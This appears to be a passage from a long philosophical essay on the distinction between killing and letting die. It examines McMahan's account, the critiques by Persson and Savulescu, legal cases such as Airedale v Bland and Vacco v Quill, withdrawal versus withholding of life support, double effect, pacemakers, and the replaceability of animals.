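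The doctor who switches off a ventilator is often not the one who started it. McMahan allows one person to stand in for another here. If two doctors work in shifts and one connects a patient whom the other later disconnects, both act as the physician in charge of the case. He thinks the second doctor lets the patient die if the first would have been letting her die by disconnecting her for the same reason. The same is true if the first doctor dies and a colleague takes over. The nephew has no such role, even if he is at the bedside.

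### The violinist

Someone can also act for a provider by carrying out her wishes. McMahan's example comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion. A woman wakes in hospital to find that strangers have connected her to an unconscious violinist whose kidneys have failed and who will die without the use of hers. Thomson argues that the woman may unplug herself. In her example, the hospital's director tells the woman that this would be "directly killing an innocent violinist".

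McMahan agrees that the woman may disconnect the violinist but denies that she kills him by doing so, because she is ending aid that she herself has been providing, unwillingly and at first without knowing it. If the violinist's enemy disconnected him while she was willing to continue, the enemy would kill him. If the tubes kept her from reaching the switch, she might ask a doctor to press it. Under a strict reading of the test, the doctor would kill the violinist, since he never provided the aid. McMahan considers it arbitrary to call the same disconnection letting die if she presses the switch and killing if the doctor presses it for her. He concludes that the doctor, as her agent, also lets the violinist die.

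If aid can be involuntary and unwitting, a great deal may count as aid. McMahan imagines a boat whose prow is gently pushing an unconscious man to shore. If the skipper notices this and drops anchor to fish, McMahan thinks the skipper lets the man die. He admits that the idea of keeping someone alive with one's own resources is vague and leaves large grey areas.

The usual methods of abortion kill the fetus, but a surgeon can also remove it whole, and it then dies because it can't survive outside the womb. McMahan classifies this as letting die. Foot disagrees, because the violinist already has a fatal disease, while nothing threatens the fetus until somebody removes it. McMahan answers with parents who leave for a holiday in Acapulco and let their baby starve. They start no fatal sequence, and he says the only threat to the baby was its own helplessness. Foot could reply that hunger is itself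 a fatal sequence, and that it was under way before the parents left. This would give her a reason to distinguish the baby from the fetus, whose supply of food and oxygen stops only when the surgeon acts.

### Whether the test is morally neutral

McMahan wants an analysis that doesn't presuppose any moral conclusion. Persson and Savulescu share this aim but argue that he fails. Their main objection is to how he treats aid that needs no further action from the provider, which he counts as still in progress as long as it depends on "resources that properly belong to the Provider". They say resources properly belong to someone if he may rightfully use them. Switching off a ventilator would then count as "letting die" because the person who does it is within his rights.

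Persson and Savulescu suspect McMahan of letting a moral verdict decide how he describes an act, a mistake he himself warns against in the case of the mother who doesn't feed her baby. A woman who leaves a baby unfed does, in one sense, the same thing whether or not she is its mother. They think that someone who switches off a machine likewise does the same thing whether or not the machine is his.

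One could defend McMahan by treating ownership as a plain legal fact. A historian can report who owned a plantation without approving of the ownership. But then the distinction between killing and letting die would depend on property law. If a hospital had unknowingly bought a patient's ventilator from a thief, it would be strange to say that the doctor who switched it off killed the patient because the hospital didn't legally own the machine. McMahan's word "properly" suggests that he means more than legal title, which makes the complaint harder to answer.

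Thomson doesn't mind if the distinction is partly moral. In a 1999 article on physician-assisted suicide, which Persson and Savulescu quote, she writes that a doctor lets a patient die only if the doctor "has a liberty-right to engage in the behavior" that leads to the death, that is, only if she has no duty to refrain from it. This separates the doctor from the nephew. It also implies that the mother who starves her baby doesn't let it die, since she had a duty to feed it. Thomson can accept that result, but she can't then defend a withdrawal of treatment on the ground that it merely lets the patient die, because we would have to know that the doctor was entitled to stop before we could describe it that way.

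Persson and Savulescu propose an analysis of letting something happen that has no moral content. You let something happen if it will happen unless you change how things are, you know that you can prevent it, you decide not to, and it happens because of that decision. The outcome is the same as if you had made no decision. A ventilator would have kept running if nobody had made a decision about it, so on this analysis whoever switches it off, doctor or nephew, causes the patient's death. Persson and Savulescu accuse the Law Lords of hiding this in the case of Tony Bland, whose feeding tube doctors removed.

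However, Persson and Savulescu don't say that the doctor *kills* the patient. For them, to kill is to produce what we would single out as the cause of death, which here is the disease. They add that if the nephew had infected his aunt, calling the removal of her life support a killing too would count two killings for one death. But on this view, a nephew who removes her life support but had nothing to do with her illness doesn't kill her either, and few people would accept that. This doesn't worry Persson and Savulescu, because they think it makes no moral difference whether someone kills or causes a death in another way.

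Andrew McGee, a lecturer in health law, agrees that withdrawing treatment is an act that causes death but still classifies it as letting die, according to BioEdge's *Life sustaining treatment 1*.

McMahan objects that if every such act were a killing, a person would kill by refusing to be a human shield. Suppose a man under fire grabs a bystander and crouches behind her, and she breaks free. The bullets hit him, but she surely hasn't killed him. Persson and Savulescu reply that she causes or enables the bullets to kill him, and that this may be permissible. They also consider the case where he wins the struggle and the bullets hit her. McMahan would probably say that the man has then caused her death. They find it curious that the same fight should end in causing a death if he wins and letting someone die if she does. McMahan could answer that they are fighting over her body, which is a good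 reason to treat the two outcomes differently, but a moral one.

Persson and Savulescu also find McMahan's view logically odd. A doctor who leaves a ventilator running lets the patient live. If switching it off is letting the patient die, the doctor lets something happen whichever she chooses. But they think the alternative to letting something happen must be to cause a change that prevents it.

### Shock and Allergy

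Persson and Savulescu think that even if McMahan's test were correct, some killings by withdrawal would be no harder to justify than letting the patient die. In their case *Shock*, a machine gives a dying man a drug, and his body adapts to it so completely that stopping it would cause a fatal shock. His doctors discover that the drug isn't prolonging his life. He will slip into a coma in a few minutes and die soon afterwards without waking. If they switch off the machine now, the shock will kill him just when he would have lost consciousness.

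Switching it off would be a killing, because it would produce a new cause of death. Yet the man would lose no conscious life. Persson and Savulescu think the doctors may do it, and ought to if it would be even slightly better for him. If killing were always harder to justify than letting die, such a small benefit could not be enough to justify killing him.

In *Allergy*, a treatment offers a patient his only chance of living longer, but it carries a small risk of a fatal reaction. He has the reaction. If his doctors leave the treatment running, it will kill him when his disease would have made him permanently unconscious. If they stop it, he will die of the disease. By leaving it running, they allow their earlier act to become a killing. Persson and Savulescu think the doctors should still leave it running if the patient wants this, because it would be marginally better for him. They then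 suppose that the doctors have to give each dose by hand. If it is permissible to leave the treatment running, it seems permissible to give the last dose, which is very close to a lethal injection.

They also use Allergy against McMahan's classification. They argue that, on his view, stopping the treatment lets the patient die of the disease and continuing it lets him die of the reaction, so the doctors let him die whatever they do. McMahan may be able to avoid this conclusion. In his general analysis, someone lets a victim die if the victim was already at risk, the agent isn't responsible for the risk, and the victim could have survived with help the agent could have given or continued. The patient in Allergy couldn't have survived with more of the treatment, because it was about to kill him.

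Neither Shock nor Allergy refutes the doctrine of doing and allowing, because that doctrine is about harm, and a patient who loses no conscious life, or who dies slightly more comfortably, has arguably not been harmed. The two cases work better as objections to a rule that forbids doctors to kill even when the patient loses nothing by dying. Someone can reject that rule and still think it wrong to kill one patient for the sake of two others.

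### Fish and firewood

In 1879 an Italian theologian, Daniel Viscosi, argued that taking a fetus out of the womb kills it, just as taking a fish out of water kills the fish. McMahan can easily answer this argument if the fish comes from the sea, because the angler never supplied the water. The case is harder if the fish hatched in the angler's own aquarium, in water he has always provided. McMahan concludes, with some hesitation, that lifting this fish out is letting it die. He points out that if the angler stopped topping up the tank and the water evaporated, most people would say he had let the fish die. He thinks removing the fish differs from not replacing the water only in that the angler does something rather than nothing, and that this difference doesn't separate killing from letting die in cases of this kind.

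Persson and Savulescu imagine that one fish from the sea has slipped into the aquarium. If the owner takes out all the fish, McMahan would have to say that the owner kills the sea fish and lets the others die.

This is a serious objection, and it is stronger because the victims are fish. We may be tempted to call the doctor's act "letting die" because we want to excuse her. Few people feel any need to excuse a man who empties his fish tank, and without that temptation it seems obvious that he kills the fish. McMahan suggests that the case is unclear because supplying a tank of water may not count as keeping a fish alive. But if an owner who fills and tends a tank isn't keeping the fish alive, it is hard to see why a hospital that plugs in a ventilator is keeping the patient alive.

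Persson and Savulescu look for another case without moral pressure among deaths that people bring on themselves. A traveller sheltering from a blizzard keeps warm by feeding a fire with wood. She then walks out into the snow and dies of cold. Because she was providing the warmth herself and the fire still needed feeding, McMahan's test seems to imply that she let herself die. Persson and Savulescu think she clearly caused her own death, and would have let herself die only by staying inside and allowing the fire to go out. They choose this example because they believe common-sense morality doesn't treat killing oneself as worse than letting oneself die. That belief is doubtful, since many people who object to suicide see nothing wrong in refusing treatment, but their description of the traveller still seems right.

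### Other ways to classify the cases

McMahan's test counts some barrier removals as killing and others as letting die. Several philosophers classify them all the same way. Quinn and Bennett count them all as doings, because the death results from something the agent did. On this view, the doctor and the nephew do the same kind of thing, and the doctor needs a justification, such as the patient's consent or the fact that death won't harm her. Quinn and Bennett need to explain why the client's phone call to her accountant seems so unlike a killing.

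Rickless, following Foot, holds that they are all cases of allowing. He suggests that we think otherwise about the falling man's enemy only because of the enemy's malice. Rickless thinks that a passer-by who moved the net to catch five people would merely allow the one to die, as the firefighter would. But the example may show only that moving the net is permissible, and a permissible act can still be a killing. Many people think that the bystander who turns the trolley kills someone but acts permissibly.

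Hanging is a problem case for Rickless. An innocent man stands on a trapdoor with a noose around his neck, and somebody pulls the lever. That person removes a barrier between the man and his death, but clearly kills him. Rickless replies that no threatening sequence existed until the lever moved, so pulling it starts one. The case is also a problem for McMahan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the executioner owns the trapdoor and uses his own resources to keep it shut, McMahan's test may imply that he lets the man die.

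Others put barrier removals in a category of their own, though they disagree about what it is and how much it matters:

- Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved. He thinks that this is morally equivalent to allowing harm if other things are equal, but worse if the resources the victim needs don't belong to the agent.
- Timothy Hall calls it denying resources. He argues that its moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource, which isn't true of pushing someone off a cliff or failing to throw a rope. He also thinks that the rules about resources, unlike those against ordinary harming, don't rest on rights that people have before there are any political institutions.
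- Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call it enabling harm. The agent does something relevant, but no complete causal process runs from the act to the harm. They think that people must bear greater costs to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, and greater costs still to avoid doing it.

The table assumes that the doctor is in charge of the patient's treatment, and that the firefighter moves his own net to save five.

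| Account | Doctor at the ventilator | Nephew at the ventilator | Firefighter with the net |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMahan | Letting die | Killing | Letting die |
| Thomson (1999) | Letting die only if she has a right to stop | Not letting die | Letting die only if he has a right to move it |
| Persson and Savulescu | Causing death, though the disease kills | Causing death, though the disease kills | Causing death, though the fall kills |
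| Quinn; Bennett | Doing harm | Doing harm | Doing harm |
| Rickless | Allowing harm | Allowing harm | Allowing harm |
| Hanser | Preventing a rescue | Preventing a rescue, made worse because the machine isn't his | Preventing a rescue |
| Hall | Denying a resource | Denying a resource to which he has no right | Denying a resource |
| Barry and Øverland | Enabling harm | Enabling harm | Enabling harm |

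Only McMahan and Thomson use different verbs for what the doctor and the nephew do. Hanser and Hall put both acts under one heading and then distinguish them by each person's rights to the machine. This seems the better approach, because it makes explicit that the difference is a moral one. It also means that the classification can't show that the doctor acts permissibly, so we have to argue separately about who may decide to stop the treatment, and why.

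### How people choose the words

*Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments* (Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2008) reports two experiments in which people were more likely to describe bad behaviour as "doing" than as "allowing". In one design, participants read about a doctor whose conduct led to the death of a homeless patient. The doctor behaved the same way in both versions of the story, but half the participants read that he was concerned for the patient's dignity, and the other half read that he despised the patient and wanted to save time and hospital resources.

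The post *What counts as killing and what as letting die?* reports that participants who condemned euthanasia were more likely to say that the doctor had ended the patient's life. That description could have led them to condemn euthanasia, rather than the reverse, since someone who already thinks the doctor ended a life has more reason to condemn him. A more informative test is to change a morally relevant fact and see whether people's descriptions change with it.

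Rodríguez-Arias, Rodríguez López, Monasterio Astobiza and colleagues (2020), in *How do people use 'killing', 'letting die' and related bioethical concepts?*, tested whether a patient's consent affects how people describe the doctor's role in the death. They recruited 184 medical students and professionals and 122 students from other fields. Each participant read about a doctor who didn't put a patient on a ventilator, one who took a patient off a ventilator and one who gave a lethal injection. Half the participants read that the patient wanted this, and the other half read that the patient opposed it. Participants then said whether the doctor had ended the patient's life or allowed it to end, and whether the doctor or the illness had caused the death. They also chose between saying that the doctor had killed the patient, let the patient die or enabled the death.

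When the patient wished to die, participants tended to treat the illness as the cause of death and to say that the doctor had allowed the patient's life to end. When the patient didn't wish to die, they tended to treat the doctor as the cause. Consent had this effect whether the doctor withheld the ventilator or gave the injection.

McMahan might have explained the ventilator results by saying that a doctor who disconnects a willing patient acts on that patient's behalf. But this can't explain the results for the injection, which doesn't withdraw any aid, or why not starting treatment looks more like killing when the patient wanted to be treated. It seems more likely that participants first decided who was responsible for the death and then picked a cause to match. If so, our calling the nephew a killer but not the doctor is poor evidence for any morally neutral test.

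Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (2014), examined the question using cases outside medicine. In their simplest case of barrier removal, a cart is rolling towards a rock that would stop it, John takes the rock away, and the cart injures Tom. They compared this with versions of Bennett's *Push* and *Stayback*, in which John pushes the cart or fails to block its path. They also included a case in which John puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of the way. In some versions John knows that Tom will be hurt and could easily prevent it, while in others he has no way of knowing.

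In their first experiment, 240 people each read one version and called it either doing or allowing harm. Answers about removing the rock fell between the two standard cases. The odds of an "allowing" answer were about 3.7 times as high for removing the rock as for pushing the cart, and about a ninth as high as for failing to stop it. For removing the rock, the odds of that answer were also nearly seven times as high when John couldn't have known about Tom as when he knew.

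A second group of 240 could also choose "enabling harm". This was the most common answer for removing the rock, chosen by 63% when John was innocent and 37% when he was culpable, though in the culpable version it received only one more response than "doing harm". For the rock that blocked Tom's escape, the corresponding figures were 77% and 53%. Barry and colleagues conclude that philosophers should recognise enabling as a third category.

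The results for pushing the cart make this less convincing. When John couldn't have known about Tom, 53% of participants said he "enabled" the harm by pushing the cart into him, though every philosopher in this debate would call that doing harm. Perhaps participants used "enabling" partly as a milder word for causing harm without being to blame. In a third experiment, on whether John should compensate Tom, participants treated enabling more like doing when John was culpable and more like allowing when he was innocent, which also suggests blame affected their answers. Barry and colleagues acknowledge that because they varied John's knowledge and guilt together, his knowledge rather than his guilt might have produced the differences in classification.

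In *Doing, Allowing, Framing*, Colombo (2024) treats the distinction between doing and allowing as a rule of thumb for picking out people who are especially responsible for a harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks it works well in standard cases but less well in cases that are unusual or leave out too much. A story in which somebody switches off a ventilator leaves out a great deal if readers aren't told what the patient wanted or who was in charge of the treatment.

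## Life support in law and in the clinic

Judges who rule on life support usually know who is in charge of the treatment and what, if anything, the patient wanted, which such stories leave out. They also have to reach a verdict that doctors can act on. In the leading English case, the patient had never expressed a wish.

### Tony Bland

Tony Bland was 17 when he went to the Hillsborough football ground on 15 April 1989 to support Liverpool. In the disaster that day, the crush punctured his lungs and cut off the oxygen to his brain, leaving him in a persistent vegetative state. His brain stem still worked, so he breathed unaided and his eyes opened, but his cortex, on which consciousness depends, had stopped working. He couldn't swallow, so nurses fed him through a tube from his nose to his stomach. The medical witnesses agreed that he would never recover, though with skilled nursing he might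 live for several years.

By August 1989 Bland's consultant thought the feeding should stop, but a coroner warned the consultant that he might face prosecution. With the family's support, the hospital trust asked the courts to declare that stopping would be lawful. The Official Solicitor, who represented Bland, argued that stopping would be murder, because it would be an act that caused Bland's death and the doctors would intend that result. Three courts rejected this argument, the last being the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, in *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993).

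Lord Goff's reasoning has four steps:

1. A doctor who stops life support omits to prevent a death from the patient's existing condition.
2. An omission is unlawful only if it breaches a duty to the patient.
3. Doctors have no duty to continue treatment that is futile, and feeding Bland was futile because he would never again be aware of anything.
4. So the doctors may stop.

A lethal injection, by contrast, would be murder, however humane the motive.

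The first step, treating the withdrawal of life support as an omission, is the hardest to accept. Lord Goff admitted that "omission" can seem the wrong word when a doctor takes a positive step, but he saw no relevant difference between stopping life support and never starting it. He added that an intruder who maliciously switched off a machine might perform exactly the same act as the doctor, but would not be omitting anything, because he would be interfering with treatment that somebody else was giving. This is close to McMahan's test, since it depends on whether the person who stops the treatment is the one providing it.

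*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* objects that removing Bland's feeding tube changed his situation and so caused his death. Persson and Savulescu contrast this with not replacing his bag of liquid food when it ran out, which would only have let him die. If the judges had admitted that the doctors would cause his death, they would have had to explain how this differed from active euthanasia, which they considered murder.

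The classification also seems to matter little, because the doctors could have left the tube in place and hung no more bags. Bland would have died just as surely, and it is hard to believe that one method could be murder and the other good medical practice. But the judges still needed to explain why a lethal injection would be different. Lord Goff ultimately answered that stopping treatment can be consistent with a doctor's duty of care, whereas the law, "for reasons of policy", doesn't count a lethal injection as part of that duty. He feared that if the law allowed euthanasia in these circumstances, it would have no logical basis for forbidding it in others.

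The doctrine of doing and allowing can't easily give a better answer. Lord Keith, another of the Law Lords, thought that living or dying must make no difference at all to someone with no cognitive capacity and no prospect of regaining it. If he was right, neither withdrawing life support nor giving a lethal injection would have harmed Bland, so a doctrine about harm gives no reason to treat them differently.

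In a passage quoted in *Procedures on Withdrawal of Life Support Treatment*, Lord Browne-Wilkinson asked instead how far the doctors had a right to go on invading Bland's body without his consent. If they had no right to continue the feeding, they couldn't breach a duty by stopping it, whether stopping is an act or an omission. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient because the treatment is good for him, so they lose that permission when it no longer is. The argument doesn't extend to a lethal injection, which would be a further invasion and need its own justification.

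One expert witness thought that the tube might count as medical treatment but that food was a basic human need. Lord Keith replied that the court should consider Bland's care as a whole. He acknowledged that if someone in charge of a baby fails to feed it and it dies as a result, they are guilty of at least manslaughter. But we can distinguish Bland from the baby without deciding whether tube feeding is medical treatment, because food benefits the baby and, on Lord Keith's view, did not benefit Bland.

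### Refusal, cause of death and intention

American courts have given more weight to what the patient wanted. Nancy Cruzan lost control of her car in Missouri in January 1983 and was without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes. Like Bland, she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on a feeding tube. She wasn't terminally ill, and experts thought she could live another thirty years. Her parents asked the hospital to stop the feeding. As evidence of her wishes, they cited her telling a housemate that she wouldn't want to live unless she could live "at least halfway normally".

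In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the parents by five votes to four. The majority started from the principle that touching someone without consent is normally a battery, so doctors need a patient's informed consent and the patient can generally refuse treatment. The majority assumed for the purposes of the case that the Constitution protects a competent person's refusal of lifesaving food and water. But Cruzan could no longer refuse treatment, and the majority held that Missouri could demand clear and convincing evidence of what she had wanted. They reasoned that a mistaken decision to continue treatment might later be corrected, while a mistaken withdrawal could not.

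None of this depends on whether removing the tube would be killing. The official summary of the judgment even refers to a surrogate's choice to "withdraw hydration and nutrition and thus cause death".

Seven years later, the same court had to compare withdrawal with assisted suicide. New York then allowed patients to refuse life support but made it a crime to help anyone commit suicide. Three doctors and three dying patients argued that this was unequal treatment, since a patient on a ventilator could hasten her death and a patient who didn't need one could not. An appeal court agreed with them. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Vacco v. Quill* (1997) overruled it, for three reasons:

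- **Refusal.** Every competent person may refuse treatment, and nobody may assist a suicide. The right to refuse comes from a right against unwanted touching, not from a general right to hasten one's death.
- **Cause of death.** A patient who refuses life support dies of her disease, whereas a patient who swallows a lethal prescription dies of the drug.
- **Intention.** A doctor who withdraws treatment may intend only to respect the patient's wishes, but a doctor who assists a suicide must intend the patient's death.

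The argument that patients taken off life support die of their underlying condition is weak, because it would excuse a greedy nephew who switched off the ventilator as well as a doctor who did so. It is also a strained account of deaths like Cruzan's, since she could have lived for decades if nurses had continued to feed her.

The argument from intention has exceptions, as the judges conceded in a footnote. A patient may refuse a ventilator because she wants to die, and her doctor may hope, out of pity, that she dies quickly. She still has the right to refuse, and the doctor still has to stop the treatment.

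The patient's refusal is a better justification for withdrawing life support. Suppose a competent patient tells her doctor to take her off a ventilator. If he continues, he forces air into her lungs against her will. Even if Persson and Savulescu are right that switching off the machine causes her death, or if it in fact kills her, the doctor has no right to keep treating her, and he must stop to respect her refusal. Quinn based the constraint against killing on a person's authority over her own body, so it would be odd to use that constraint to justify treating her body in a way she has forbidden.

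A patient who requests a lethal injection also expresses authority over her body. But she gives the doctor permission to act on her in a new way, whereas a patient who refuses treatment takes permission away, and he might have good reasons not to use the new permission. We can therefore accept that refusal justifies withdrawing treatment without deciding whether euthanasia is permissible. The argument doesn't apply to Bland, who left no instructions, or to a dog on a ventilator, which can't give or withhold consent in the relevant sense.

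*Vacco* upheld New York's right to ban assisted suicide but didn't require any state to do so. Legislatures elsewhere have increasingly permitted assisted dying. The Netherlands has had a statute on euthanasia and assisted suicide since 2002, and Belgium has also legalised euthanasia. Most Australian jurisdictions now allow voluntary assisted dying under strict conditions, according to *Culture, ethics and clinical practice for intensivists managing end of life care* (Ueno, Modra and Warrillow, 2026). The number of places that permit active euthanasia or assisted suicide has grown rapidly, but as of 2025 they were still a minority worldwide, and far more countries accept the withdrawal of life support.

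### Starting and stopping treatment

Lord Goff relied on the *equivalence of withholding and withdrawing*, the claim that stopping a treatment is no harder to justify than never starting it. This is different from the equivalence of killing and letting die, which he rejected, drawing a sharp line between stopping treatment and giving a lethal injection. Persson and Savulescu accept both equivalences, and find it absurd that withdrawing aid could be wrong if never giving it was permissible.

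This is too broad as a general principle. McMahan's rescuer may not carry the drowning man back out to sea, even if he was free not to rescue him. The claim is more plausible when limited to ongoing treatment.

*Position statement of the Brazilian Palliative Care Academy* (Vidal, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) defends the view that withdrawing life support is morally equivalent to withholding it, using a story about an elderly woman with advanced dementia who has left written instructions that she wants only comfort care. When she arrives at hospital struggling to breathe, her husband tells the doctors about her instructions, and they relieve her symptoms without putting her on a ventilator. In a second version, traffic delays him, and she is already on a ventilator when he arrives. It would be absurd to keep her on it just because of the traffic.

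This example is convincing because she had refused ventilation, and her refusal has the same force whether the doctors learn of it before or after they start. We can learn little from it about a patient who is benefiting from a ventilator and wants to stay on it.

Another argument is that if doctors could never stop a treatment they had started, some patients would refuse treatment that might have saved them. Vidal and colleagues imagine a man with a severe lung infection who has a real chance of recovery on a ventilator but refuses it because he is afraid of dying attached to a machine. He may agree if his doctor promises to withdraw the ventilator should the treatment fail. Ueno and colleagues report that in most Australian jurisdictions the law treats stopping a non-beneficial therapy as equivalent to not starting it, so doctors can try a treatment when they are unsure whether it will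 work.

A doctor who withdraws a ventilator after a ten-day trial also has more evidence about whether it helps than one who never tried it, so in this respect withdrawing is easier to justify than withholding. But the argument concerns the effects of a rule against stopping. Someone who thinks withdrawal is worse in itself could still allow it after a trial, because the patient agreed in advance to stopping.

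Predictions can be wrong even after a long trial. In 1976 a New Jersey court allowed doctors to take Karen Ann Quinlan, who was in a persistent vegetative state, off a ventilator. According to Vidal and colleagues, hers was the first case in which a court authorised this. Her doctors expected her to die, but she lived until 1985. Withdrawing life support therefore does not always end a life, whereas a lethal injection is meant to leave no chance of survival.

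Many clinicians who consider withholding and withdrawing treatment ethically equivalent still find withdrawing harder. Ahlerup, Malmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Swedish Intensive Care Physicians' Attitudes Towards Withholding or Withdrawing Life‐Sustaining Treatment*, asked doctors about critically ill children. Of those who replied, 89% agreed that there is no ethical difference between the two. However, only 55 of the 360 doctors invited gave complete answers, and those with settled views may have been more likely to reply. The figure is weak evidence about Swedish intensive care doctors in general, and weaker still about doctors elsewhere.

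The same survey suggests that refusal isn't the only reason these doctors would accept for withdrawing treatment. Asked about a case in which both the child and the guardians want treatment to continue, 73% thought withdrawing it could be ethically acceptable. Only about a quarter thought it acceptable to continue treatment that both wanted to end. To justify withdrawal against a patient's wishes, a doctor has to argue that the treatment does no good, as the judges did in Bland's case, or that somebody else needs it more.

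The equivalence is most doubtful when somebody else needs the treatment more. If a hospital takes a ventilator from a recovering patient, she loses something she was relying on and hasn't agreed to give up. She may have a stronger claim to it than a patient who has just arrived, even if both need it equally. A defender of equivalence could answer that arriving first is often luck and the second patient loses just as much by dying.

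Public opinion on rationing doesn't clearly support either side. Strand, Sandman and colleagues (2025), in *Nuanced Public Support for Rationing Treatments by Withdrawing and Withholding*, studied decisions not to fund a treatment publicly. They randomly assigned 1,404 UK adults to rate eleven statements about either withdrawing or withholding treatments from 1 to 7. Average support for rationing by withdrawing treatment was 3.61, and by withholding it 3.57, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

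But the similar averages combine differences in opposite directions. Participants were more willing to accept withdrawing than withholding when a doctor and patient had agreed beforehand that a treatment might not be cost-effective enough to provide (4.38 against 3.99). They were also more insistent that doctors should consider each patient individually before withdrawing a treatment than before withholding one. When the same people judged one detailed case in a companion study, they found withdrawing more problematic than withholding. Perhaps people respond to what the patient was led to expect, rather than holding a general view about withdrawing and withholding.

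### Whether double effect does better

Double effect might seem a better way to justify withdrawal, because it doesn't require us to decide whether switching off a ventilator is an act or an omission. A doctor who withdraws treatment can foresee that the patient will die and intend only to spare her the burdens of treatment, but a doctor who gives a lethal injection can't claim to intend only relief, since the injection relieves suffering only by ending the patient's life.

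Arima (2025), in *Intending to avoid the treatment burdens only*, defends this justification but says that it works only if the treatment itself is burdensome. For example, a patient with advanced cancer may refuse chemotherapy to avoid the side effects and then enjoy some months without them. She doesn't need to die early to get what she wants. Dialysis can be similar. Arima cites a study of patients aged 70 or over with end-stage kidney disease, in which median survival was 4.3 years with dialysis and 2.4 years without it. A patient might reasonably give up that extra time to avoid constant hospital visits.

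Baruch Brody objects that families usually want to end the patient's condition, not the treatment. They say things like "Mama wouldn't have wanted to live this way." Arima answers that the treatment may be part of what makes the patient's life so bad, and that people can want to end a difficult way of living without wanting to end the life.

This answer fits chemotherapy better than a ventilator. Daniel Sulmasy describes a man whose neurological disease has left him unable to make decisions, in severe facial pain and dependent on a ventilator that causes him little discomfort. His wife wants the doctors to switch it off. Sulmasy thinks this is justified, but that double effect can't justify it, because avoiding slight discomfort can't outweigh the loss of a life. Arima replies that the pain makes the man's life less worth prolonging, so even a small benefit might outweigh its loss. On this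 view, the wife may take the pain into account when deciding, but she must not aim to end the pain.

Arima's distinction is coherent, but it is hard to believe that the decision should depend on it. Almost anyone in the wife's position would want above all to end his pain. It would be strange to tell her that she may have the ventilator switched off if her real concern is the tube in his throat, but not if it is his pain.

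Double effect also forbids some refusals that the law protects. In one of Arima's examples, a woman injured in a car crash refuses a blood transfusion because she would need a wheelchair for the rest of her life. The transfusion itself is hardly a burden, and she can avoid the wheelchair only by dying, so Arima concludes that double effect doesn't justify her refusal. Even if we agree that she is making a terrible mistake, the doctor has no right to force the transfusion on her if she is competent and understands the choice. He can intend simply to respect her decision, whatever she intends by it.

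Bland is an awkward case for the opposite reason. He couldn't feel the tube, so removing it spared him no discomfort. A defender of double effect could point to the indignity of his treatment or his family's distress, and Arima does count burdens on families. But it seems simpler to say the treatment did him no good.

### Pacemakers

A pacemaker, usually placed under the skin, sends electrical pulses to the heart. Some patients' hearts would stop without it, and a doctor can turn it off from outside the body. Riisfeldt (2023), in *Overcoming Conflicting Definitions of “Euthanasia,” and of “Assisted Suicide”*, classifies turning off a device that works continuously as withdrawing treatment, and turning off one that is only on stand-by as withholding it. A doctor could therefore press the same button for two patients and withdraw treatment from one while withholding it from the other. If withholding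 and withdrawing are equivalent, this makes no moral difference, but it doesn't settle whether the doctor kills either patient.

Suppose a patient with advanced cancer depends on her pacemaker and asks her doctor to turn it off. The device is already keeping her alive and needs little from the hospital except occasional checks and eventually a new battery. It therefore resembles the seal on the factory pipe more than a ventilator, and McMahan's test seems to imply that turning it off is a killing. He might avoid this by saying that the device is now hers and the doctor only acts for her. Double effect doesn't help much to justify turning it off, since the pacemaker causes her little discomfort. She wants to escape the cancer, and turning off the device helps her do so only by ending her life.

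The patient's refusal may still justify turning off her pacemaker, because each pulse acts on her body and she no longer consents to it. But it is hard to say when something implanted in a patient stops being a treatment and becomes part of her, and a pacemaker is somewhere between a ventilator and an artificial heart valve. A valve also keeps a patient alive, but few people would think a surgeon had to remove it on request.

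A pacemaker's battery gives some reason to treat the device more like a ventilator. The patient could surely refuse an operation to replace a failing battery, and her doctors would then have to let her heart stop. It would be odd if she could refuse the pulses when the battery was about to run out but had to accept them for years if it was new. Someone who thinks the pacemaker has become part of her body will reply that turning it off damages a working body, whereas leaving a failing battery in place does not. On that view, a doctor who turns it off needs the same kind of justification as for a lethal injection.

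## What death takes from an animal and from a human

A competent patient can refuse a ventilator, and her refusal largely explains what her doctor may do. A dog can't refuse treatment or agree to a lethal injection. If it is wrong to kill a healthy dog painlessly in its sleep, the obvious explanation is that the dog loses something by dying, since it neither objected nor suffered.

An animal loses the same thing whether someone kills it or lets it die. What it loses can't settle whether killing is worse than letting die, because how someone contributes to a harm could matter as well as the harm's size. But deciding whether a driver may run over one dog to save a person requires some idea of how large the two harms are.

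### Replaceable animals

The essayist Leslie Stephen wrote in 1896, "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon," meaning that if nobody ate pork there would be no pigs. The utilitarian Peter Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the replaceability argument. A farmer who painlessly kills a contented pig takes away the rest of its happy life, but he also breeds another pig that would not otherwise have existed and will be just as happy. If only total happiness matters, replacing the first pig with the second makes the world no worse.

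The argument works only for animals whose lives are good, so it doesn't excuse factory farming. It may also justify practices that meat eaters would reject. Singer imagines parents who have a clone made of each child, genetically altered so that its mind never develops beyond an infant's. The clones live happily until surgeons kill them painlessly for their organs, and the fees pay for the next generation of clones. Anyone who thinks pigs are replaceable has to say the same about the clones or explain why it matters that the clones are human.

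One response is to consider only those who will exist whatever we decide. Singer rejects this because of a case from Derek Parfit. A pregnant woman refuses a harmless pill that would cure a defect in her fetus. Another woman conceives now and has a child with the same defect, although by waiting three months she could have had a different child without it. Both children have lives worth living, but only the first could have been better off, since the second would not otherwise have existed. Yet the two women seem to act equally wrongly, so the lives of those who might have existed must also count.

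Parfit's example supports replaceability less than it seems to. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, points out that the same number of children will exist whatever Parfit's women do, whereas replacing a pig adds to the number of pigs that ever live. It is hard to believe that creating someone who will live to 60 is as important as saving a 20-year-old who will then live to 80, although each choice adds sixty years of life.

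Singer limits replaceability by appealing to preferences. An animal with no sense of its own future can't want to go on living, so killing it in its sleep frustrates no desire about the future. The only loss is some future pleasure, which another animal's pleasure can make up for. A being that sees itself as existing over time usually does want to go on living, and creating someone else doesn't satisfy that desire.

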